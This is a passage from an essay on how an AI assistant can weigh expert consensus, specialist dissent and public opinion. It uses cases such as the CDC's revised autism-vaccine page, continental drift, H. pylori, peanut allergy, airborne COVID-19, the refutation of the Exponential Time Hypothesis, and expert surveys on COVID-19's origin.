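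No new study prompted the CDC to revise its web page on autism and vaccines. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) connects the revision to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines who had become health secretary, and cites press reports that the CDC's career scientists were neither involved in it nor aware of it. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics responded that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and also found that the most rigorous studies do not support a link.

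The new version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* relies mainly on the point that studies "have not ruled out" a link. That is true of any harm, because studies can limit how large an effect could be but can't show that it is exactly zero. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children. Those who had received the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. These results are compatible with no effect or an increase of up to about 2 percent, but not with the vaccine being a major cause of autism.

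The page is better supported where it distinguishes between vaccines. It acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence of no association for MMR. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites reviews by the Institute of Medicine in 2012 and a federal research agency in 2014 and 2021, which found too little evidence to decide either way. FactCheck.org agrees that researchers have not tested every vaccine individually. They instead tested proposed causes, such as a mercury-based preservative, the number of vaccines given, and the aluminium in some vaccines, and found no link. A careful answer would include this distinction. "Nobody has studied this particular vaccine on its own" is a much weaker claim than "this vaccine may cause autism", and the page encourages readers to infer the second from the first.

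The page's use of a 2025 Danish study on aluminium is harder to defend. The study followed more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium and autism. The page's selected results come from two of the study's supplementary figures and appear to show a risk. The journal's editor says the secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 27 would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

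The page also argues that public belief is a reason to investigate, noting that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children think vaccines played a role. Public opinion can legitimately guide which questions deserve attention, as Wynne argued. But researchers have already studied whether vaccines cause autism for more than 25 years, and the parents' belief is not evidence that they do.

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the new page with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a physician and chair of the Senate health committee who had voted for Kennedy's appointment. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with one that reads "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the CDC also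 promised updates as reliable evidence becomes available, but left the rest of the page unchanged. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith and backed the nominee for CDC director, but still described the page as wrong. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* confirms that the page still said studies had not ruled out a link, and NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that it still cited a recently retracted 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine.

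Policy moved further from the research that summer. On 10 August 2026, President Trump issued an executive order to reduce childhood vaccine recommendations. He had publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism. A week later, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own investigation had produced no evidence of a link.

In November 2025, a model instructed to follow the CDC rather than the relevant researchers would have changed its answer to parents worried about vaccines and autism overnight, although the evidence had not changed. An assistant can normally treat an official agency's position as a summary of what specialists think, as long as it checks that the specialists still agree. In this case, there were public signs that they did not: the wording changed without new research, the agency's scientists were reportedly not involved, and medical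 associations objected at once. If a user asks, the assistant should also tell them that the CDC now says something different and explain why researchers reject it, because the user may well find the page anyway.

Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer feel they can send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some have begun writing their own.

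## How often expert consensus has been overturned, and who was right first

An assistant that follows expert consensus will be wrong whenever the experts are. People often cite famous scientific mistakes as a reason to trust experts less. How much less depends on how often experts are wrong, whether the evidence at the time pointed elsewhere, and who was right first. Four well-known reversals help answer the last two questions, but they can't show how often experts are wrong, because they are famous as examples of expert error.

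### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America match, and some rock formations continue from one continent to the other. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Glaciers also left deposits in parts of India and southern Africa that are now hot.

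Most geologists rejected continental drift for half a century, and they had some good reasons. Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also thought Europe and America were separating at about 2.5 metres a year, roughly 100 times the true rate. His critics explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean. This was the weakest part of their case, because continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and shouldn't sink into it.

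Some specialists disagreed with the majority. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit spent years comparing rocks on both sides of the Atlantic and defended continental drift in a 1937 book. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock under the crust could carry the continents, which is close to the modern explanation. Opposition was strongest in the United States, so a survey of geologists would have given different results in different countries.

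Surveys of the sea floor changed geologists' minds. New rock forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans, and as it cools it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If the sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, it should carry magnetic stripes in the same order on both sides. Researchers found this pattern in the 1960s, and by 1967, 55 years after Wegener's proposal, most geologists accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents.

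Opinion polling barely existed in Wegener's lifetime, and most people had probably never thought about whether continents move. In surveys for the US National Science Foundation in the 2000s, about 80 percent of Americans agreed that they do. These people presumably learned this from experts after expert opinion had changed.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors thought acid caused stomach and upper intestinal ulcers. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* gives their rule as "no acid-no ulcer". An older hypothesis was that bacteria caused them, but many doctors believed no germ could survive in stomach acid. According to *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, interest in the bacteria declined after a US researcher reported in 1954 that he had found none in 1,180 stomach samples. *Rethinking the history of peptic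 ulcer disease and its relevance* disputes the importance of that study, because most ulcer researchers had already given up the bacterial hypothesis.

Evidence also supported the acid theory. Drugs that reduced acid healed most ulcers, though the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach biopsies. *Managing dangerous liaisons* describes how he also saw a link between the bacteria and the degree of inflammation. Other scientists had seen such bacteria but had failed to grow them. Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, succeeded in 1982. In their 1984 study, all 13 patients with ulcers of the upper intestine carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. This didn't show that the bacterium caused the ulcers, since it might simply grow well in damaged tissue.

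Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, not an ulcer, so the experiment supported only part of his claim. *Publish or perish* describes a man nobody believed who made himself ill and then cured himself with antibiotics. Clinical trials provided much better evidence. In an Austrian trial from 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 8 percent of patients whose treatment included antibiotics and in 86 percent of those who received only an acid-reducing drug. In 1994 a consensus panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium, 12 years after Warren and Marshall first grew it.

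The experts were partly right about acid, which does much of the damage in an ulcer. About half of the world's population carries *H. pylori*, but most carriers never develop an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that the bacterium does not.

The public did worse than doctors at identifying the cause of ulcers, which many people blamed on stress or spicy food. In a 1997 CDC survey, about 60 percent of Americans still named stress as the cause, and only about a quarter named an infection. An assistant that gave weight to public belief would have been slower to correct its answer.

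### Keeping peanuts from infants

In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that infants with a family history of allergies should avoid peanuts until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. The reasoning was plausible, because a child can't develop an allergy to something its immune system has never encountered. But no trial had tested whether avoiding peanuts prevented the allergy. The UK department was more tentative in its advice to mothers, telling them that they "may wish to avoid" peanuts during pregnancy and breastfeeding, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*.

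Experts lost confidence in this advice before they knew the right answer. The American academy dropped its recommendation in 2008, and the British government followed in 2009. According to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, US experts found in 2010 that there was too little evidence to support delaying allergenic foods. Meanwhile, the estimated share of American children with a peanut allergy had risen from 0.4 percent in 1999 to about 2 percent. The advice may have contributed to the rise, but it can't fully explain it, because British officials issued theirs in response to an increase that had already begun.

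In the mid-2000s, British researchers noticed that peanut allergies were far more common among Jewish children in the UK than among those in Israel. They later measured rates of 1.85 percent in the UK and 0.17 percent in Israel. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* points out that the two groups have similar ancestry but very different diets in infancy. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that British parents usually kept peanuts from their babies, while Israeli parents often gave them a peanut snack called Bamba. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison justified a trial but not a change in advice.

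That trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), enrolled 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The researchers pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract and excluded 76 who reacted strongly, because they probably had the allergy already. They randomly assigned the others to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat them at least three times a week, totaling 6 grams of peanut protein weekly. At age five the children ate peanut under medical supervision to see whether they were allergic. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* and *Prevention of Food Allergy* give the results.

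| Infants | Allergic at five, after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five, after eating peanuts | Infants who must eat peanuts to prevent one allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |
| No reaction to the skin test | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Slight reaction to the skin test | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |

These percentages count every child in its assigned group, even if the family didn't keep to the diet. Parents knew which group their child was in, but that could hardly explain such a large difference in a supervised food test. The protection lasted in a follow-up study in which the children stopped eating peanuts for a year. The results, published in 2015, apply directly only to infants at high risk. In 2017, US experts issued new guidelines recommending early peanuts for most of these infants.

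Israeli parents had been doing the right thing, but they fed their babies Bamba because it was a popular snack, not because they thought it prevented allergies. Researchers would have learned very little from polling these parents about their beliefs. They learned more by comparing what parents did in two countries and counting the allergic children.

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus mainly spread through droplets that infected people cough or breathe out and that soon fall to the ground, so people should wash their hands and stay at least a metre apart. If the virus also floated in the air of a room, people would need ventilation and better masks as well.

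*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the view to Charles Chapin, a US health official who argued in 1910 that diseases rarely spread through the air. He was reacting against the old belief that bad air caused most epidemics, which had turned out to be wrong about cholera and malaria. Researchers did not demonstrate that tuberculosis spreads through the air until 1962, and even then most experts treated it as an exception. Many guidelines also classed every particle larger than 5 micrometres as a droplet that falls quickly, although particles many times that size can float long enough for someone to inhale them.

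The main evidence in early 2020 that the virus spread through droplets was that people mostly caught it from someone nearby. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, as with cigarette smoke. Infection at close range is about equally likely under either theory, so it does little to show which is right.

Other observations favoured airborne spread. On 10 March 2020, 61 people, one of whom had symptoms, attended a choir practice in Washington state, and 52 of the others became confirmed or probable cases. Nishiura and colleagues (2020) analysed 110 early cases in Japan and estimated that the odds of passing on the virus were almost 19 times higher indoors than outdoors. The analysis was small, but droplets fall just as quickly outdoors as indoors, so the difference also suggested airborne spread. In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter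 asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Many of them specialised in aerosols, the tiny particles that float in air, while much of the WHO's advice came from experts in hospital infection control. The WHO and the CDC both acknowledged airborne spread more clearly in the spring of 2021, a little over a year after the WHO's post.

Public behaviour is hard to interpret here. Many Europeans and Americans disinfected their groceries, which fits the official advice of the time. People in Hong Kong and Japan quickly started wearing masks, partly out of habits formed in earlier epidemics. That was sensible, but masks also block droplets, so wearing one doesn't show that a person believed the virus was airborne.

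### The answers that the evidence supported

A user could not have expected an assistant to know the results of later research, but in some of these cases the assistant could still have given better answers than the consensus.

| Question and date | Answer that the evidence of the time supported |
|---|---|
| Have the continents moved? (1930) | Probably not by any force that Wegener proposed, but the matching rocks and fossils are a serious problem for the alternatives. |
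| What causes ulcers? (1980) | Acid plays a large part. Nobody knows why ulcers keep returning after treatment. |
| Should a high-risk infant avoid peanuts? (2000) | Official advice says yes, but no trial has tested whether avoidance helps. |
| Is COVID-19 airborne? (late March 2020) | Most known infections happen at close range, which is compatible with airborne spread. Ventilation is a cheap precaution. |

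An answer about ulcers in 1980 would have been incomplete, but the evidence at the time didn't support bacteria as the leading explanation. On peanuts and COVID-19, an assistant could have found the weakness in the consensus without any new discovery. Experts had little direct evidence, and officials stated their conclusions more firmly than that evidence justified. To notice this, an assistant would have had to read the experts' studies as well as report what most of them believed, and see that the important studies had not been done.

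### How often doctors abandon established practices

Medicine has the best figures on how often experts are wrong, because researchers often run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A Decade of Reversal*, by Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013), reviewed articles published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

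One of the reversals concerned a common operation for knee arthritis, in which surgeons wash out the joint and smooth its surfaces. In a trial with 180 patients, some had the operation and others had only cuts in the skin. Those who had the operation did no better. Surgeons had seen many patients improve after the operation, but patients also improved after the sham surgery.

Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals in just over 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals, or about 13 percent. This doesn't conflict with Prasad and colleagues' finding, because the total includes trials of new treatments as well as established ones. Prasad and colleagues' 146 reversals are 11 percent of all 1,344 articles they reviewed on medical practices, old or new.

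The 40 and 13 percent figures don't measure the chance that a randomly chosen medical belief is wrong. Trials are expensive, so researchers mostly test practices that someone already doubts. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work, and researchers test 50 of those 100 but only 75 of the 900 that work. The trials would then reverse 50 of 125 practices, or 40 percent, although only 10 percent of all practices don't work. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, which would raise the figure further.

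There is also a bias in the other direction. Some practices seem so obviously right that doctors would consider it unethical to withhold them in a trial, and a few of these may not work either. Nobody can calculate the overall rate from the trials alone.

The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of evidence. Many of the practices that failed rested on a plausible mechanism, or on comparisons between patients who had chosen different treatments. An assistant should be much less confident about a practice with this kind of support than about one that has passed several large trials, even if doctors agree equally strongly about both. The figures also give no reason to trust public opinion instead, since patients had usually accepted the same practices as their doctors.

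### Whether past failures undermine present theories

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan raised a broader doubt by listing theories that were successful in their day and that scientists now reject. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that light waves travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory that scientists still accept, there might be six that they reject. His list challenges the view, held by many philosophers, that a theory that makes successful predictions must be at least roughly true because otherwise its success would be a miracle. It also gives reason to doubt that success guarantees the truth of current theories.

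In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford gives a reason to expect such failures. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but they can only eliminate the rivals they have thought of. Darwin explained heredity by supposing that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive organs. The modern explanation hadn't occurred to him. Today's scientists may also have failed to think of the right theory.

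Stanford's argument fits the four cases badly. Someone had already proposed that continents move, that bacteria cause ulcers and that viruses can spread through the air, and researchers were considering the possible benefit of eating peanuts early in life years before the trial. In each case, the experts knew of the alternative but underestimated it. An assistant could therefore have described the alternative to users at the time, which it can't do for a theory that nobody has thought of.

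Ludwig Fahrbach replies to Laudan in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011). He estimates that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so at least 80 percent of it dates from after 1950. Most of Laudan's examples come from before 1900, when scientists had done only a small part of the work. Over the later period, which contains most of the evidence, the best-supported theories, such as atomic theory and evolution, have been stable.

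K. Brad Wray objects that scientists could have said this in any period. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of it is always less than 60 years old. A physicist in 1900 could have used the same reasoning to defend Newton's mechanics, a few years before relativity replaced it. Fahrbach argues more convincingly that modern theories have passed many more tests, and more precise ones, than the theories on Laudan's list. That is a reason for confidence in those theories, but not in everything scientists currently agree on. Vickers's answer also covers only some of what scientists agree on, because he considers a claim safe only when a near-unanimous and diverse community supports it.

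Laudan's list is selective in the same way as the medical trials, because he chose theories that he knew had failed. And much of what scientists learned using a false theory remained true after the theory was rejected. Sadi Carnot used caloric theory to work out the maximum efficiency of a steam engine, and engineers still use his result. Most users ask an assistant about results of this sort, such as whether a pesticide kills bees at a given dose. A new theory of how nerve cells work might change the explanation for the bees' deaths, but not the finding that the dose kills them.

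### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Historians have to reconstruct what experts believed from old publications, and they already know the outcome. Opinions that experts wrote down beforehand are better evidence. A case from October 2026 provides such opinions, though it concerns a mathematical question that was settled by proof rather than observation. Before the proof, experts still had to judge from incomplete evidence, much as they do in the sciences.

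The question concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. But each condition rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a program has to try only the other seven. This reduces the number of steps to about 1.91ⁿ, which still grows exponentially.

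In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some number *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, holds that as the puzzles' conditions get longer, no method can stay much faster than trying every setting. Computer scientists used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard.

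On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new method's exponent as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is smaller than *cn* for any constant *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is also false. Anthropic released its own refutation, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

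In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written about two years earlier. It called ETH "widely believed" and said he believed it because many people had looked for a fast method without success and because it seemed right to him. The note said much the same about two other hypotheses, that certain problems about sums and shortest paths have no substantially faster methods. AI had refuted all three that October. A fourth assumption he favoured had turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four.

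Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist now at MIT, had been more doubtful. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of slides from about 2014, he wrote that he believed SETH was false and that this was a minority opinion. He later published probabilities for a range of open questions, which *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) discusses. He gave only 80 percent to the claim that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Most of his colleagues were far more confident. In *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview with Peterman, he explains his doubt by saying that researchers keep finding surprisingly fast methods, but when they prove that something is hard, it is usually something they already expected to be hard.

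In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow called the 20 percent chance that Williams gave P = NP nearly 20 points too high. He argued that people who cite past surprises ignore the far larger number of theorems that turned out as expected, and that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. Fahrbach made a similar argument from recent stability. The refutation of ETH shows the weakness of this reasoning, since a field can be stable for 30 years and then lose several assumptions in a month. But Fortnow was writing about P ≠ NP, which is still open. He was less sure about SETH, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in it, though he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future.

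Williams was therefore right about SETH when most of his colleagues were not. That doesn't mean he predicted the fall of ETH, which is a weaker claim and was harder to refute. One success is also little evidence of how well calibrated he is. He told Peterman that he found it useful to believe SETH was false because it gave him research ideas. A researcher can reasonably choose beliefs for that reason, but an assistant shouldn't treat them as probability estimates without checking.

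These cases are not a random sample either. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that one fast method is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while a proof that it is hard has to rule out every possible method. Mathematicians can therefore refute a false hypothesis about hardness far more easily than prove a true one. Williams joked in his slides that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. Gasarch's score of one out of four would probably be better if someone could settle all the assumptions he believes.

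The case still shows why an assistant should be less confident in claims that rest mainly on nobody having found a counterexample, and why it should check whether anyone has tried again recently. Experts believed ETH largely because clever people had looked for a fast method and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched, and AI systems can now search in ways that people had not.

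The practical answer for most users hardly changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method does no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone who asked whether their scheduling software would now run faster should have received the same answer in November as in September. Few members of the public had heard of the hypothesis, so public opinion could not have helped.

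### Dissenting specialists and the public

Experts are sometimes wrong, so an assistant should be less than certain of what they say. But their errors alone don't justify giving the public more weight, just as experts' overconfidence alone doesn't in an opinion pool.

Suppose a certain kind of expert consensus is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a substantial group of qualified specialists dissents in 80 percent of the cases where the consensus is wrong and 20 percent of the cases where it is right. Learning of such dissent quadruples the odds that the consensus is wrong, raising the probability from 10 percent to about 31 percent. If most of the public disagrees with experts in 40 percent of cases, whether or not the experts are right, learning that the public disagrees leaves the probability at 10 percent.

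As a hypothetical example, if the public disagreed with experts in 60 percent of the cases where the experts were wrong and 40 percent of those where they were right, its disagreement would raise the probability that the experts were wrong from about 10 percent to 14 percent. But in each of the four actual cases, people with relevant training were right first, and nothing suggests that the public was ahead of the experts.

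Many of those people worked just outside the field that usually studied the question. Wegener was a meteorologist, Warren a pathologist, not a stomach specialist, and many of the scientists who argued for airborne spread were engineers and chemists. A survey limited to researchers who publish mostly on the topic would have left them out, so an assistant also needs to look for objections from neighbouring fields.

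An AI assistant shouldn't simply side with dissenters, because most of them turn out to be wrong, even though historians remember the ones who were right. The petroleum geologist Arthur Meyerhoff kept attacking plate tectonics after almost all of his colleagues had accepted it. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist, argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such doubts seriously, and his government delayed effective treatment. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg had better credentials in his subject than Barry Marshall had when he argued that *H. pylori* causes ulcers, so an assistant could not have used credentials to decide which of them to believe. It could have used the treatment trials, in which patients recovered when drugs attacked *H. pylori* and lived much longer when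 drugs attacked HIV.

In the example above, specialist dissent raises the chance that the consensus is wrong to 31 percent, but the consensus is still more likely to be right. An assistant should normally give the experts' answer with less confidence, and describe the objection and what would settle it.

Ordinary people have sometimes been right before the experts about things they had seen themselves. In the eighteenth century, villagers in several countries reported that stones had fallen from the sky. A committee of the French Academy of Sciences, which included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, examined one of these stones and concluded that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, questioned witnesses in different villages and found that their accounts agreed with one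 another and with where the stones lay. Scientists soon accepted that meteorites are real. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, the villagers knew something from experience that a national poll would have missed.

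## How to answer when experts are split: the origin of COVID-19

Scientists now agree that COVID-19 spreads through the air, but they still don't know where the virus came from. The first known outbreak was in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. Many scientists think an animal passed the virus to people, perhaps at a market there. Others think the virus escaped from one of the city's laboratories. An assistant that follows the experts has no single answer to repeat, so what it should say depends on how they disagree.

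### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a user asks whether a pesticide weakens honeybee colonies over the winter. Half the experts might be 95 percent sure that it does, because of laboratory tests, and the other half 95 percent sure that it doesn't, because of field trials. Or every expert might give a probability of 50 percent, because nobody has followed treated colonies through a winter.

| | Two confident camps | Everyone unsure |
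|---|---|---|
| What 100 experts say | 50 say 95%, 50 say 5% | 100 say 50% |
| Average probability | 50% | 50% |
| Experts who gave the right answer only a 5% chance | 50 | 0 |
| Average Brier score of an individual expert (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

An assistant that reported only the average would give the same answer in both cases. That might be enough for a user who had to bet on the question today, but for most other purposes the two cases call for different answers. If there are two camps, half of the experts have made a serious mistake, and someone might find it by rereading the existing studies. The assistant should describe the laboratory tests and the field trials, explain why each camp discounts the other's evidence, and warn the user that any one expert will sound nearly certain. If everyone is unsure, rereading the studies won't help, so the assistant should say that nobody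 knows and describe the missing winter study.

A few dissenters from a settled view don't amount to a split among experts. Peter Duesberg's rejection of HIV as the cause of AIDS didn't make the cause uncertain, and an assistant that said "experts disagree" about it would create false balance. An assistant should state the settled view plainly and explain the dissent to users who ask.

Experts can also agree on the facts but disagree about values or definitions. Two entomologists may both expect treated colonies to lose a tenth of their bees, but only one calls that "weakening". No study of bees will settle this, so the assistant should give the figure and say that the entomologists define "weakening" differently.

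### How the IPCC separates likelihood from confidence

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and a doctor who knows almost nothing about a new drug might also give it a 50 percent chance of working. One good trial could move the doctor's estimate to 5 or 95 percent, but another toss wouldn't change the estimate for the coin.

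The IPCC therefore uses two scales in its climate reports. Its *confidence* scale describes the basis for a finding. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. None of the levels corresponds to a percentage.

The *likelihood* scale gives the probability that a finding is true. These are its main terms.

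| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One sentence in the summary of the IPCC's 2021 report uses both scales. The report calls it virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense across most land regions since the 1950s, and expresses high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 percent. "High confidence" means the IPCC judged the evidence and agreement to be strong, but it has no number attached, so an assistant that translated it into "a 90 percent chance" would be making the figure up.

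The IPCC normally uses likelihood terms only for findings in which it has high confidence. Intelligence agencies often have to judge what is likely from much poorer evidence, so they may call something "most likely" and add that they have low confidence in that judgement. The origin of COVID-19 is a question of this kind, and anyone who repeats only the "most likely" part makes the finding sound much firmer than it is.

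### The evidence for an animal and for a laboratory

The fullest recent review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an outside group of scientific advisers. The group considered whether the virus passed to people from animals, escaped by accident during research, arrived on frozen food from abroad, or escaped after scientists deliberately modified it. It found no new evidence for the frozen food hypothesis and no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate modification over natural mutation. That left spread from animals and a research accident as the two main possibilities.

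The best evidence for an animal origin comes from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. Worobey and colleagues (2022) found that many of the people who fell ill in December 2019 lived close to the market, including patients with no known connection to it. Samples from the market contained genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 probably began with animals sold at markets.

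But none of the market animals that investigators tested had the virus, and they didn't test the live raccoon dogs. The outbreak may also have begun elsewhere and grown at the market. Nobody has found the virus's immediate ancestor, which would probably share more than 99 percent of its genome. The closest known relative, from a bat, shares 96.8 percent.

The case for a laboratory origin starts with geography. In testimony to the US Senate, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright pointed out that in 2019 Wuhan's laboratories had the world's largest collection of bat coronaviruses related to SARS (Ebright (2024)). He considers the pandemic's start in the city at the centre of this research strong evidence for a laboratory origin.

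The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reported on the city's best-known laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology (ODNI, 2023). According to the report, some of the institute's researchers probably took inadequate safety precautions with SARS-like viruses, and some of its genetic engineering methods left no trace. But the agencies had no indication that the institute had the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. Several researchers there were ill in autumn 2019, but some of their symptoms didn't fit COVID-19, so the agencies concluded that the illnesses supported neither hypothesis.

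Two scientists can accept all of these facts and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both start out thinking an animal origin is 50 times as likely as a laboratory accident, because most earlier epidemics of new viruses came from animals. One thinks that an outbreak is 25 times as likely to start in Wuhan if a laboratory caused it, and that early cases are 10 times as likely to cluster around the market if an animal did. Her odds are 50 ÷ 25 × 10, or 20 to 1 in favour of an animal origin, a probability of about 95 percent.

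Her colleague thinks that an outbreak is 100 times as likely to start in Wuhan if a laboratory caused it than if an animal did. He gives the market cases no weight, because a crowded market would spread any virus and doctors looked for patients there first. His odds of an animal origin are therefore 50 ÷ 100, or 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. They disagree only about how surprising it would be for a natural outbreak to start in Wuhan, and whether the map of early cases shows where the virus spread or where doctors looked. A user who knows these two points can understand the dispute much better than one who hears only "95 percent" and "33 percent".

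### A survey of 168 experts

People often made claims about what "most experts" believed about the origin of COVID-19 before anyone had surveyed a broad sample of them. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports such a survey, conducted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank. Of the 1,138 experts invited, 168 in 47 countries gave usable answers. The respondents were 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 specialists in biosafety, biosecurity or evolutionary genetics. On average, they gave a natural origin a probability of 77 percent and a research-related accident 21 percent.

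| Probability of a natural origin | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 96–100% | 42 |
| 86–95% | 46 |
| 51–85% | 48 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 11–49% | 18 |
| 0–10% | 5 |

Just over half of the experts (88 of 168) were confident in a natural origin, giving it a probability above 85 percent. Most of the other 80 leaned towards it less strongly or were unsure, and only five were equally confident that the origin was not natural. "Experts are divided" would therefore wrongly suggest two camps of similar size. "Experts agree" would also mislead, because nearly half were less confident and about half of all the respondents thought that major gaps in knowledge remained. The median was 90 percent, but a minority of low answers pulled the average down to 77.

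The survey also shows why the share of experts who favour a claim isn't the probability that it is true. Of the experts surveyed, 136 of 168, or 81 percent, thought a natural origin more likely than not. If each of those 136 had said 55 percent and each of the others 45 percent, the share would still have been 81 percent, but the average probability would have been 53 percent. If the 136 had said 99 percent instead, the average would have been 89 percent. The real share and the real average happened to be close, so they are easy to confuse.

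The average of 77 percent is closer to what a user wants, but it is a linear pool that gives every expert equal weight, even though some knew little of the research. Giving the better-read experts more weight would probably have made little difference, though, because the average answers of those familiar with at least four studies of the origin did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

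Medical Brief reports that some people on social media praised the survey as important and global, while others called it a "fake study". The low response rate is a reasonable concern, because experts with strong views may have been more willing to take part. Ackerman and colleagues excluded countries that the research group Freedom House rates as "not free", to reduce the risk that governments would pressure respondents. This left out China, where scientists may know most about the early outbreak but can't speak freely about it.

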